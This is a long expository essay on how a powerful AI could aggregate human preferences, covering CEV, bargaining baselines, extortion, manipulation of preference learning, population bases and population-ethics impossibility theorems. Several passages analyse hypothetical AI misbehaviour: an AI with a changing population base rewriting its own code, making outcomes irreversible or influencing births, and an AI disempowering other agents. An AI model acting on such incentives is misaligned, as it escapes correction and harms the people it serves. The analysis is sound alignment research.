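The Nash rule requires choosing a baseline, d, instead of weights. Suppose Ben's status quo were worth 4 to him instead of 0. The products would be 6 × 1 × 5 = 30 for Q and 1 × 5 × 8 = 40 for R, so the rule would choose R, Ben's favourite. Someone who is already comfortable gets more from the bargain because they lose less if it fails. An AI that bargained from today's distribution of wealth and power would preserve much of that distribution.

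The random dictator is a baseline that treats everyone alike. If bargaining fails, a random draw picks one person, and the AI does whatever that person likes best. Ana would choose P, while Ben and Chen would choose R. The expected utilities are then (10 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4 for Ana, (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6 for Ben and (4 + 8 + 8)/3 = 6.67 for Chen. Q gives Ben and Chen only 5 each, so they would prefer the draw and reject Q, the compromise that won when the baseline was the status quo.

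Nothing is better for all three than the draw. If we weight Ana's utility by 8, Ben's by 4 and Chen's by 9, P and R both total 116, Q totals 113 and S totals 0. Any lottery at least as good as the draw for everyone must also total 116, so it can contain only P and R. Raising the chance of P makes Ben worse off, and raising the chance of R makes Ana worse off. The bargain is therefore a 1/3 chance of P and a 2/3 chance of R, and it no longer includes Q.

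### Extortion

The random dictator entered the discussion of CEV through a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates to a parliament negotiate on behalf of rival moral theories. In the version for CEV, each delegate represents one extrapolated person. Delegates can use most of their influence on the questions they care about most, so a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could prevail if most people gain little from the cruelty. The delegates must negotiate as if one randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome, although it will not. This protects minorities, since under ordinary majority voting 51% of people could do anything they liked to the rest.

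Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that the same feature lets a tiny group extort everyone else. Suppose that a few fanatics sincerely want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment, because they must assume that even a few votes have some chance of deciding the outcome. The heretics' delegates must assume this too, and they can remove the threat only by agreeing to a lesser punishment. They will agree if they prefer it to a small chance of the maximum. The lesser punishment may be horrific if the AI can devise something far worse.

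Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital's page and illustrated it with a numerical example. Suppose 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If Heaven is worth 1 to the others and nothing at all is worth 0, drawing a random dictator gives them at best 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would rather give up the entire future and be left with nothing. If Hell is 1,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, the draw is worth −9.01, and they would even accept an agreement nine times as bad as Heaven is good. Yudkowsky called this "more-than-sufficient reason" to reject the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, perhaps including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

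Returning to the status quo as the baseline removes the threat of Hell, since the 99% would never accept less than they have now. But the fanatics keep some power if they really want other people to suffer, because they then lose whenever other people's lives improve. Almost every improvement would leave them below the baseline, and the Nash rule excludes it unless the others can compensate them. The plain sum is less exposed to both problems, because no one can veto an outcome and no threat changes the total. How well it protects people depends on the weights, and on whether the fanatics' utilities are scaled so that their wishes could outweigh everyone else's suffering.

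Cederborg proposes restricting which preferences count. A preference about a person, Steve, enters the negotiation only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if he would approve of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics can then no longer bargain with his torture. The same rule protects everyone else.

This removes the case Cederborg designed the rule for, but the rule needs a test for when a preference is about someone. A wish to hurt Steve clearly counts, but a wish to own the land he lives on, or to ban his religion for everyone, could be classified either way. The rule also doesn't protect beings outside the population base, such as artificial minds that the AI might later create for someone to mistreat.

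### Weighing harm more heavily than help

The programmer Tim Freeman proposed treating harm and help separately in *Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that he was circulating by 2007 and that later writers date to 2009. The AI multiplies a person's gain by a compassion coefficient, or multiplies their loss by a respect coefficient and subtracts the result. If everyone has the same two coefficients, this has the same form as C above, with k equal to the ratio of respect to compassion.

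Freeman (2007) explained in a mailing-list message, *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, why the coefficients for compassion and respect should differ. If they are equal, the AI takes money, or even internal organs, from one person whenever another needs them slightly more, and those who stood to lose would want to get rid of it. If respect is far larger than compassion, the AI does almost nothing, because nearly every action harms someone a little, and even breathing uses oxygen that others could have had.

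Freeman wanted the ratio to be as high as possible while still giving the AI a reason to prevent most violent crime, and guessed about 10. At that ratio, the AI stops an attack if the victim would lose more than ten times what the attacker would gain. He suggested finding a better figure by showing the AI videos of violent crimes and having it estimate the victim's loss and the attacker's gain.

With a ratio of 10, if the AI in the running example starts from S, it picks R, because no move from S makes anyone worse off and R has the largest total gain. If the world is already at Q, the AI stays there, because moving to R scores 7 − 10 × 5 = −43. It would also stay at P or R. The outcome therefore depends on the state of the world when someone switches the AI on, as it does in Nash bargaining from the status quo.

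The coefficients also require a common scale. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised this objection on the same list, and Freeman (2007), in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, replied that the AI would estimate each person's utility as a whole number within fixed limits, for instance from 0 to 1,023, and take a weighted average. He argued that people routinely compare utilities; nearly everyone would agree, for example, that one person's wish to be alive tomorrow outweighs another's wish for dinner. He reasoned that if human brains can make such judgements, some algorithm can too. This supports the existence of a procedure for easy cases, but it does not show that people's judgements agree in hard cases or that fixed limits reproduce those judgements. The limits are also a form of range scaling and have the same sensitivity to extreme outcomes.

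In *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, a post on his investment blog, Peter (2007) objected that Freeman had tuned his parameters to match present intuitions. Freeman worried, for example, about whether an AI sent out for groceries would pay the grocer. Peter argued that if property rights serve people, an AI that understands human utility should discover this unaided, and if it concludes that something else works better, people should perhaps accept the conclusion. Freeman's message contains the partial answer that people who expect to lose will fight the AI. He chose the ratio so that the vast majority would be no worse off if the AI worked as designed. The extra weight on harm might also protect against mistakes, but only to a limited extent, because the AI estimates harms and benefits by the same method.

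### A separate world for each person

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can merge human preferences without sacrificing somebody's interests. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) therefore proposes skipping aggregation. He assumes that an AI can learn each person's values. Each person would then live in a separate simulated universe that adjusts to that person's extrapolated wishes. Their minds could run as software, or their bodies could stay in the physical world while robots looked after them.

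The AI now picks a separate world x_i for each person and maximises each u_i(x_i), instead of picking one x for everyone. Ana gets a world like P, and Ben and Chen each get one like R. Their utilities are 10, 9 and 8, which no shared outcome in the table can match, and the AI never has to compare Ana's utility with Ben's. Yampolskiy also claims that people could undo actions they regretted, and that a failure of the AI running one universe would harm only that universe. He says people could also visit one another's worlds, or share one on terms that suited them both, with the option of a "divorce".

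The method requires each person's utility to depend only on their own world. Yampolskiy acknowledges an exception for people who want to control others and might sabotage their universes or the physical world. Kinder preferences also break the condition. A father may want his actual daughter to do well, and a convincing copy of her would not satisfy that wish. Yampolskiy suggests making people forget that they live in a simulation, which would remove the father's distress without giving him what he wanted.

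The separate worlds would share the same physical resources. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that the galaxies around ours have enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, which is ample if people want happy, ordinary lives. But a commenter on Arbital's page pointed out that many people also have preferences about the world at large, and that fulfilling any of them takes resources from the others. The AI that controls the physical world must still divide those resources, which Yampolskiy lists as an unsolved problem. He describes the inhabitants of the simulations as characters without consciousness, but a user who wanted realistic victims might get beings that can suffer, and the AI would need a reliable way to tell the difference.

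Yudkowsky had considered private universes in 2004 and thought them acceptable as an outcome but not as a starting point. People who decide together can later choose to live apart, but if the AI separates their wishes from the outset, they have no joint process for changing the rules of separation, so any mistake in those rules is permanent. His hardest case is a six-month-old infant, whose own extrapolated wishes might not include becoming an adult. An AI that followed those wishes strictly could turn the child into something its parents would not recognise. A defender of personal universes could let parents or a collective vote decide for infants, but that brings back some of the aggregation the proposal was meant to avoid.

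### Why people may misreport what they want

Every formula so far takes the utility functions u_i as given. If the AI learns them from what people say or do, people may gain by misleading it, as Ana could under range scaling. Ben can do the same under the Nash rule by claiming that Q is worth only 1 to him. Q's product then falls from 150 to 30, so R wins with 72 and Ben gets 9 instead of 5. The rule's immunity to rescaling does not prevent this, because Ben has changed the ratio between his utilities for Q and R.

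The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. If there are at least three possible outcomes and people may have any preferences, the only deterministic rule under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting is one that always follows a single person. Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to rules that use chance. If nobody can gain by lying under such a rule, it must be a random mixture of rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one person choose from a fixed set of lotteries. The random dictator is one such mixture. Nobody gains by lying under it, but when it serves as a bargaining baseline, people can still extort others while telling the truth about their preferences.

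*Perceptions and Truth* (2013) calls Gibbard's theorem "a rather weak impossibility result", because most engineered systems deal with a narrower range of preferences, for which other honest rules often exist. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* likewise suggests fitting the rule to what its designer already knows about people's preferences. These remedies suit auctions and other limited tasks, but restrictions on preferences are harder to justify in a formula for Friendly AI, which has to cover anything people might care about.

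Fickinger and colleagues applied Gibbard's theorem to robots that learn by watching people. In an assistance game, a robot acts for a human whose goals it must infer. When there are several humans, each has a reason to influence what the robot infers. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the paper, explains why exaggeration works when the robot uses a common method, trying to match the average of the features it sees in people's demonstrations. Suppose Ana wants the robot to spend 20% of its time in the garden and Ben wants 50%. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot settles on 35%. If Ben demonstrates 80% instead, the average rises to the 50% he wants.

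The best lie is also easy to compute, so computational difficulty does not protect against lying. In the first version's simulation, two people guided a robot on a 5-by-6 grid with three kinds of feature. One person valued the first two kinds about equally. Honesty was this person's best strategy when the other person cared only about the first kind, but not when the other cared only about the third. The later version gives the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages.

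People have less reason to mislead a robot if the demonstration itself matters to them. In a single choice with whole-number payoffs no larger than M, a person who acts against their real preference loses at least 1, while misleading the robot gains them at most M. If people care more than M times as much about their own action as about the robot's, honesty is always the better choice. A smaller weight on their own action also helps. For a vote among three people over three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculated that a third of possible preferences give a voter some opportunity to gain by misreporting. The share falls to a ninth if voters also receive the option they vote for and value that as much as the result. This works for a robot that learns from people at their jobs, but not for choices about the whole future, because nobody can first act out a preference for one civilisation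 over another and live with the consequences.

### Whether reading minds would solve this

The 2004 design lets the AI work from a complete readout of a person's brain, or from an approximate model of their mind, instead of relying on reports. An accurate readout would show that Q is worth 5 to Ben, whatever he claimed. Gibbard's theorem would then no longer be an obstacle, since it concerns people who can choose what to submit.

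People could still change the preferences that the AI reads. If Ben knew years in advance that the AI would use the Nash rule, he might train himself to despise compromises, or raise his children to do so, and the AI would then find a real dislike of Q. Brain scans would not prevent extortion either, because the fanatics in Cederborg's example are sincere and a scan would confirm it.

The extrapolated people in the AI's calculation can also answer strategically if they know how the AI will use their answers. Arbital considers this problem for a design in which the project's contributors may veto the outcome, and proposes deleting any concern about the veto from the extrapolated people. To do the same for bargaining, the AI would have to separate Ben's dislike of Q from his wish to get a better deal than Q, and the two may not be separate in Ben's own mind.

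## Who counts as a human alive at the time

Every aggregation rule needs a list of the people whose utility functions it combines. Leaving Ben off the list changes the plain sums to 14 for P, 11 for Q and 9 for R, so the AI chooses P instead of R. The usual population base is every human alive when someone switches the AI on. The designers have to choose the base, because the AI can't work it out from people's wishes without first knowing whose wishes to consult.

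### Yudkowsky's case for the living

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the programmers start with all living humans and let the majority's extrapolated wishes determine whether to include chimpanzees later. On Arbital, he defended this choice partly on the grounds that one aim of CEV is to give people no reason to fight over the AI. If the programmers included only their friends, everyone else would have a reason to oppose the project. The programmers also couldn't persuade outsiders in advance that their friends' extrapolated wishes should prevail, unless those outsiders expected to share them. Yudkowsky therefore regards "everyone alive" as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

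He also argues that leaving out other mammals at first can be corrected later. If people would decide on reflection that other mammals deserve a say, an AI that follows their reflective wishes will give mammals one. But if the designers mistakenly include mammals from the start, the mistake may be permanent. Extrapolated animals might also want things that the people who included them would regret, such as a world in which they rule over other animals that suffer.

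As Yudkowsky points out, both arguments would also justify consulting only the people who built the AI. The builders could widen the base later if that was right, and they might dislike what everyone else turns out to want. To include all of humanity but not all mammals, he needs a further argument, which is about fairness between living people. People who want animals protected can use their share of influence to protect them, and he thinks building that protection in beforehand would be unfair to people who do not care. Animals do not sponsor the project and cannot withdraw support from it.

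He treats other candidates in a similar way:

- All sapient beings in the universe. Many might have wishes as alien to us as those of a parasitic wasp, and they are not here to protest.
- The dead. Their wishes would be less alien, and some of them contributed to the project's ideas, such as the mathematician I. J. Good. But the living can choose to include them, and the physicist Leo Szilard will not return to complain if they don't.
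- Infants, uncontacted peoples and cryonics patients, whose bodies are kept frozen in the hope of revival. They cannot support or oppose the project either, but Yudkowsky includes them, provided that the cryonics patients can be revived. Ignoring powerless living people seems worse to him than ignoring the dead, they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might object.

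This reasoning uses two tests, the first of which is who can cause trouble for the project. That test would exclude infants and uncontacted peoples. The other test, who will have to live in the resulting future, would include many animals and everyone born later. Neither test alone picks out living humans, so the case for drawing the boundary there depends heavily on its simplicity.

### Rival boundaries

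A commenter on Arbital denied that living humans are the obvious group to count. One person might want equal weight for everyone alive, another for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, and a third for every human who has ever lived. A rich person might prefer weights that match people's current influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. The commenter thought people could argue for an alternative to any of these choices.

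The commenter also questioned whether equal weights would prevent conflict. They take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and these people are well placed to obstruct the project. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the obvious policy is to give each person enough influence that they gain nothing by defecting. In the running example, if Ana has three times the influence of Ben or Chen and the weights reflect this, the AI chooses P, as it did when her scale was tripled.

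This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would accept equal weights without argument. It is weaker against the claim that equal weights are fair, because a settlement meant to placate the powerful will usually favour them. Yudkowsky appeals to both fairness and peace, which can justify different bases.

A base that initially includes everyone may also shrink. In 2004 Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of people were selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He did not want the programmers to forbid this, because they might also rule out something sensible that they had misunderstood. He also disliked weighting people by wisdom and kindness, because he thought programmers who defined those qualities themselves would be taking over the world by proxy.

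Arbital later proposed a partial safeguard. The AI first works out what everyone's extrapolated wishes recommend, and the project's contributors, also extrapolated, may only approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore others' welfare if they held unchecked power. If the contributors reject the second result too, the AI shuts down. Anyone removed at the second stage can hardly complain about not being consulted, since they would have treated others the same way. But the safeguard gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, which sacrifices some of the equality that made the original base attractive.

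### Including other sentient beings from the start

The main argument for a wider base compares animals to people left out of a narrower one. Suppose the base contained only men, or only the head of the company that built the AI. Everyone else might still do well, if the people in the base turned out on reflection to care about them. Few would accept that risk when a base of all humans was available. Animals face the same risk under a base of all humans, and there is more reason to worry about them because people tend to care most about those who resemble themselves. In factory farming, for example, people tolerate a great deal of suffering in other species for small benefits to themselves.

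Suppose R depends on keeping ten hens in conditions that each hen would rate at −2, while the hens would rate P and Q at 0. If the hens are in the base, R's total falls from 18 to −2, and the AI chooses Q. If they are outside it, Q wins only if Ana, Ben and Chen lower their combined rating of R by more than 2. To do that, they would have to give the hens' suffering more than a tenth of the weight the hens give it. Yudkowsky is in effect betting that extrapolated people would care that much.

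The question matters more for digital minds, meaning sentient beings that run as software. They are easy to copy, it may be hard to tell whether they suffer, and a civilisation might create enormous numbers of them for research or entertainment. One response is to include in the base any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Its wish to avoid agony would then count directly, without depending on human sympathy. This also partly addresses the worry about strange or predatory preferences, because the intended victims would be in the base too and would object.

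Including animals and digital minds in the base also creates problems. If every being had an equal share, insects would outweigh people by number, and humans would have to choose any other weighting. An AI that values digital minds but misjudges their suffering might create a vast number of miserable ones, which an AI indifferent to such minds would have less reason to do. Trying to include animals might also provoke so much opposition that they ended up worse off. These are reasons for caution about building such an AI, but they do not show that a hen's suffering doesn't matter.

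Digital minds also make the count easy to manipulate. If Ana could run as software and made two copies of herself, the base would contain three people with her preferences. This has the same effect as tripling her scale, so the AI would choose P. The definition of a human therefore has to exclude copies or count a person and all their copies as one. Locating people in the AI's physical model of the world is a separate problem.

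### Scoring a future by the people alive in it

A fixed base is set once, when someone switches the AI on, while a moving base is recomputed at each later moment. With one kind of moving base, the AI judges each possible future by the utilities of the people who will be alive in it, which gives the AI an incentive to influence births and deaths.

Suppose the AI maximises average utility. With all three people alive, P scores 14/3 (about 4.67) and R scores 18/3 = 6. But if Ben dies and the AI brings about P, the average is 14/2 = 7, so the AI prefers this to R with everyone alive. The highest-scoring future is P with only Ana left, which scores 10. Ana and Chen might rate P lower out of grief if Ben died, but the AI would still prefer P without him to R unless their combined ratings fell by at least 2. Ben's own wish to live has no effect, because the AI doesn't count him when it scores a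 future in which he is dead.

Adding utilities instead of averaging them removes the reward for Ben's death, since his utility in P is 0. Adding still rewards the death of anyone whose utility is below zero, and it rewards creating satisfied people. If the AI leaves Ana, Ben and Chen in the status quo, S, and creates 19 minds with a utility of 1 each, the total is 19, which is more than R's 18. The new minds could have very simple wishes, such as for a particular lamp to stay lit. With enough resources, the AI could create so many of them that nothing it did for the original three would noticeably change the total.

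The zero point of each utility function also matters if the set of people counted can change. With a fixed list of people, the zero points are only conventions, but when the number of people varies, adding 5 to every utility function adds 5 to the total for each extra person, which favours larger populations. A mind with a utility of −1 lowers the total, but it raises the total if the zero of its scale is moved down by 2. So besides comparing gains between people, the AI needs to know the level at which a person's existence starts to add to the total.

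### An AI whose base will change

A safer moving base consists of the people who are alive when the AI makes each decision. Ben is alive when the AI considers letting him die, so his objection counts. Minds that do not exist yet have no say in whether the AI creates them. The drawback is that the AI's goals now change over time, and the AI can foresee this.

Today's base is Ana, Ben and Chen, and the AI prefers R. Suppose that within a year Ana dies and Dev is born. Dev's utilities are 9 for P, 8 for Q and 0 for R. The table shows the totals for the expected base and for some other bases the AI might arrange. Eve is an invented person whose utilities are 5 for R and 0 for P and Q.

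| People in the base | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chen (today) | 14 | 16 | 18 | R |
| Ben, Chen, Dev (next year) | 13 | 18 | 17 | Q |
| Ben, Chen (Dev never born) | 4 | 10 | 17 | R |
| Ana, Ben, Chen, Dev (Ana survives) | 23 | 24 | 18 | Q |
| Ben, Chen, Dev, Eve | 13 | 18 | 22 | R |

By today's totals, switching from R to Q loses 2, so the AI has a reason now to make R irreversible before next year or to rewrite its own code to keep the current base. It also has a reason to prevent Dev's birth or to arrange Eve's. Saving Ana would not help, because Dev's arrival changes the choice whether or not she lives. The AI might also try to influence what Dev grows up to want.

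All of this can happen even when the AI works as designed. Each year's AI serves the people alive that year, and today's AI treats its successor as a rival with slightly different goals.

The incentive disappears if the living care enough about letting later people choose. If Ana, Ben and Chen each rate a locked-in R one point lower, its total falls to 15, below Q's 16, and today's AI will leave the decision to next year's AI. Supporters of a moving base for all sentient beings similarly expect the extrapolated living to realise that any minds they create will join the base, and so to avoid flooding it with minds that are easy to please. But by the same reasoning, the living would have reason to keep out anyone who would outvote them, as Dev would.

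### What a fixed base cures and what it costs

With a fixed base of Ana, Ben and Chen, the AI chooses R this year and next. It gains nothing by preventing Dev's birth or arranging Eve's, because neither will ever be in the base. Ben's view of his own death still counts after he dies. If he gives −50 to a future in which P comes about and he dies, that future's total is 10 − 50 + 4 = −36, so the AI has no reason to bring it about. Extra minds matter only as much as the original three want them to exist. The zero points of people's scales no longer affect the AI's choice.

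The loss falls on Dev, who gets 0 from R and has no weight of his own. In two centuries, everyone in the base may be dead, yet the AI would still serve their wishes. Eckersley warns in a footnote that systems that pool the preferences of existing agents could create what economists call a dictatorship of the present.

Yudkowsky recognised the tension in 2004, when he compared the six billion people then living with the trillions or more who might follow them. He thought that some key decisions belonged to the living but should remain open to later generations. When discussing whether someone should inspect the AI's plans before they took effect, he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and gave the example of an American of 1800 judging the America of 2000. He wrote that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A fixed base of people raises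 the same difficulty.

His remedy is to extrapolate people's wishes. If the people of 1800 would have come to accept interracial marriage after learning more and thinking longer, an AI that followed their extrapolated wishes would not have prevented it. This helps later generations only if extrapolation reaches the conclusions they would reach themselves. Extrapolation does not resolve disagreements that no amount of reflection would remove, as would be the case if Dev simply wanted a different future from Ana.

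The people in a fixed base could also vote to hand control to a moving base, since CEV's first version is allowed to replace itself. They might include safeguards for their descendants, but the handover would bring back the incentives to control births unless the safeguards addressed them.

The formula could also count everyone who will ever live, which would treat Dev and Ana alike. But who that includes depends on what the AI does. To choose between a future with ten people and one with a thousand, the AI needs a way to rank populations of different sizes.

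### An impossibility theorem about populations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that adding up welfare leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Averaging welfare avoids this but has its own absurd results. Suppose 100 people have a welfare of 10 each. Adding 100 people at 8 lowers the average to 9, while adding one person in torment at −80 lowers it only to about 9.11, so averaging favours adding the tormented person.

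In *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (2000), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that such trouble is unavoidable for any rule that meets three reasonable conditions, because together they imply at least one of three counter-intuitive conclusions. Eckersley presents the theorem as a choice among six unattractive options, and every complete ranking of populations must involve one of them.

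A simpler theorem has a very short proof, which Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives in three lines. Let whole numbers stand for levels of lifetime welfare, with 0 for a neutral life, 1 to 3 for lives barely worth living and a large number A for an excellent life. The ranking must be transitive and meet three conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance. If two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with the higher welfare is better.
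- Dominance Addition. Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.
- Inequality Aversion. Take any three welfare levels, high, middle and low, and any number of people at the high level. For some number of people at the low level, the mixed population is no better than one of the same total size with everyone at the middle level.

Start with m people at level A. By Dominance Addition, this is no better than m people at A + 1 together with C people at 1, for any C. By Inequality Aversion, some C is large enough that this mixed population is no better than m + C people at 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, m + C people at 3 are better still. Writing n[w] for n people at welfare w, the argument is

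m[A] ≼ m[A + 1] + C[1] ≼ (m + C)[2] ≺ (m + C)[3].

So m + C people whose lives are barely worth living are better than m people with excellent lives, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

With m = 10 and A = 100, a rule that sums welfare accepts C = 990. The steps go from 10 people at 100 (population W1, total 1,000) to 10 at 101 and 990 at 1 (W2, total 2,000), then to 1,000 at 2 (W3, total 2,000), and finally to 1,000 at 3 (W4, total 3,000). A rule that averages welfare violates Dominance Addition. It rejects the first step because the average drops from 100 to 2, even though the original ten are better off and the other 990 have lives worth living.

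Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In response, Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, presents a worse one, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For any very happy population and any number of people in terrible suffering, it is better to have the sufferers and enough people whose lives are barely worth living than to have the happy population. Adding up welfare also leads to this conclusion. Ten people at 100 total 1,000, but 100 people at −100 and 11,001 people at 1 total 1,001. According to his theorem, no ranking of populations can meet four other conditions and a requirement slightly stronger than avoiding this conclusion. Thomas later found a mistake in the proof and repaired it by proving a slightly weaker result, which Thomas considered not much less repugnant.

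These theorems still apply to an AI with a fixed base. U_A ranks futures with different populations, so if its ranking is transitive, it must violate one of the conditions. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chen care only about themselves, the AI is indifferent between a thousand later people at welfare level 2 and the same number at level 3, which violates Egalitarian Dominance. With a fixed base, what the living care about determines which condition U_A violates.

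### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function, or any other complete ranking of outcomes. He considers having the AI learn goals from human feedback, but this does not help if the result is still a complete ranking. He also considers a fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare, but one of them can swamp the other as the population changes. If the score is the total plus 1,000 times the average, each part contributes 10,000 for 1,000 people with a welfare of 10 each. For a million people with a welfare of 1 each, the total contributes 1,000,000 and the average only 1,000.

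Eckersley prefers to build the uncertainty into the AI's objective, in one of two ways. The first is a partial order, in which the AI may treat two outcomes as incomparable instead of ranking one above the other or calling them equal. In the example, someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion wants W1, the ten excellent lives, to be at least as good as W4, the thousand poor ones. The AI cannot suspend judgement about only that pair, because the other steps imply that W4 is better. Eckersley proves that in any cycle of this kind, an AI that violates none of the conditions outright must leave at least two of them uncertain. It could, for instance, also suspend judgement between W1 and W2.

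The second way is to give each comparison a probability of being right. The four comparisons in the cycle cannot all hold, so every complete ranking violates at least one of them. The four probabilities of violation must therefore add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 1/4. In general, in a cycle of n + 1 comparisons, at least one comparison must have a probability of violation of 1/(n + 1) or more.

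These results measure how much uncertainty the conflict requires, but they do not remove the conflict. Arrhenius's definition of a population ranking already allows incomplete rankings, so an AI with a partial order does not satisfy all his conditions either. Eckersley claims only that it is better for an AI to leave a condition unsettled than to violate it outright.

An AI must still act when it cannot compare its options. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal or do more research, and he admits that none of these is ideal. Treating incomparable options as interchangeable can be harmful. An AI planning for W4 could switch to W1, which it cannot compare with W4, and then to W2, which it cannot compare with W1. It would end up planning for 10 people at 101 and 990 at 1, which it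 ranks below the thousand people at 3 it began with. Keeping a record of past choices could prevent this, but the AI's decisions would then depend on the order in which options came up.

Probabilities make it easier for the AI to act. One of Eckersley's rules is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads the next one by some margin, and otherwise to ask for help. But if designers let the AI assign utilities under each theory and maximise their probability-weighted average, that average is itself a utility function. Because it ranks every option, the impossibility theorems apply again.

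Eckersley also conjectures that uncertainty would make an AI less dangerous. If a powerful AI has an open-ended objective and is certain of it, he expects it to disempower other agents in almost all cases. If its objectives are uncertain, he expects it to do so only when those agents threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof of either conjecture. The second is doubtful because an AI that is uncertain which of several objectives is right may still seek control over resources useful for all of them.

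Other critics reject the conditions themselves. Knutsson points out that some people deny that happiness in some lives can make up for suffering in others. They can reject Arrhenius's condition, in the 2011 theorem, that enough large gains to people with poor but positive lives outweigh a slight loss to one person, even if that person is already suffering. This reply does not affect the three-line proof, in which every life is worth living.

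The three-line proof is more vulnerable at Inequality Aversion. As Thomas explains, the condition is plausible partly because a finite number of small steps seems to lead from an excellent life to one barely worth living. Someone will deny this if they think excellent lives are better in kind, so that no number of small gains to others could justify giving them up. An AI built on that view would violate the continuity axiom and so would have no ordinary utility function either. Denying that welfare can be measured precisely helps less, because Arrhenius's *An impossibility theorem in population axiology with weak ordering assumptions* needs only that some lives can be ranked as better or worse than others, not by how much.

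A last reply is that the theorems may not matter in practice. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* raises the possibility that the same climate policy is best under every plausible ranking of populations. Most choices made by an AI with ordinary powers might not depend on the ranking either. But a superhuman AI that could fill the galaxy with either a few splendid lives or a vast number of mediocre ones would face a choice that does depend on it.

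## Inferring a person's utility function

Ana's utilities of 10, 6, 1 and 0 were assumed. A real person has no such column of numbers for an AI to copy, so the AI has to infer her utilities from what she does, what she says or what happens in her brain. This is hard because people's choices often fit no utility function exactly, and because even a complete record of someone's behaviour is compatible with any goals at all.

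### Choices that go round in a circle

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms guarantee a utility function only for people whose preferences obey them. One axiom, transitivity, rules out circular preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for people who would reliably violate it, using five gambles that each offered a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
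|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so nobody could calculate an expected value. Tversky thought some people would overlook the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. The difference in chance between a and e is large, so he expected the same people to choose e.

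Eight of the eighteen Harvard undergraduates in a trial session showed roughly this pattern. These eight came back for five weekly sessions and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to disguise the repetition. After each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

Six of the eight participants violated transitivity, if a preference is defined as the option a person chose more than half the time. A statistical test rejected transitivity for five participants. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. No utility function can rank options in a circle, with a above b, b above c, c above d, d above e and e above a. Another participant described his rule for choosing almost exactly as Tversky had predicted. When asked whether the rule could lead to such a circle,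 he thought not but was unsure.

Because Tversky selected these eight people, the experiment does not show how common such circles are. The circles also depend on the options. Of 36 other students, 13 passed the same screening test with these gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances.

### Noise, moods or real cycles

Critics replied that people with transitive preferences can still make circular choices if they make errors or change their minds. If someone ranks the gambles differently on different days, the choices they make most often between each pair can form a circle, just as majority votes among three people can. *Risky decision making* calls the evidence for circular preferences inconclusive for this reason.

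This explanation cannot account for every pattern of choices. The first participant ranked a above d 45% of the time and d above e 85% of the time, so at least 30% of his rankings must have put a above d and d above e. He should therefore have chosen a over e at least 6 times in 20. He did so 3 times, but chance could easily produce that gap with so few choices.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to test whether preference cycles are just errors. People decide more slowly, and make more errors, when they value two options almost equally. If errors caused the cycles, most cycles should therefore include a slow decision. The paper reanalysed two earlier experiments and counted a decision as fast if it took less than that person's median time. Cycles with only fast decisions made up 54% of all cycles in one experiment and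 90% in the other. A fast decision by this measure can still be a mistake, so the paper also develops a stricter test, under which a substantial share of the cycles in both experiments still count as real. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found that cycles can be the most common pattern, though they used lotteries designed to produce them.

Both explanations create a problem for the formula. If the cycles are real, u_i does not exist. If they come from changing moods, one person has several utility functions, and the AI needs a rule for aggregating them.

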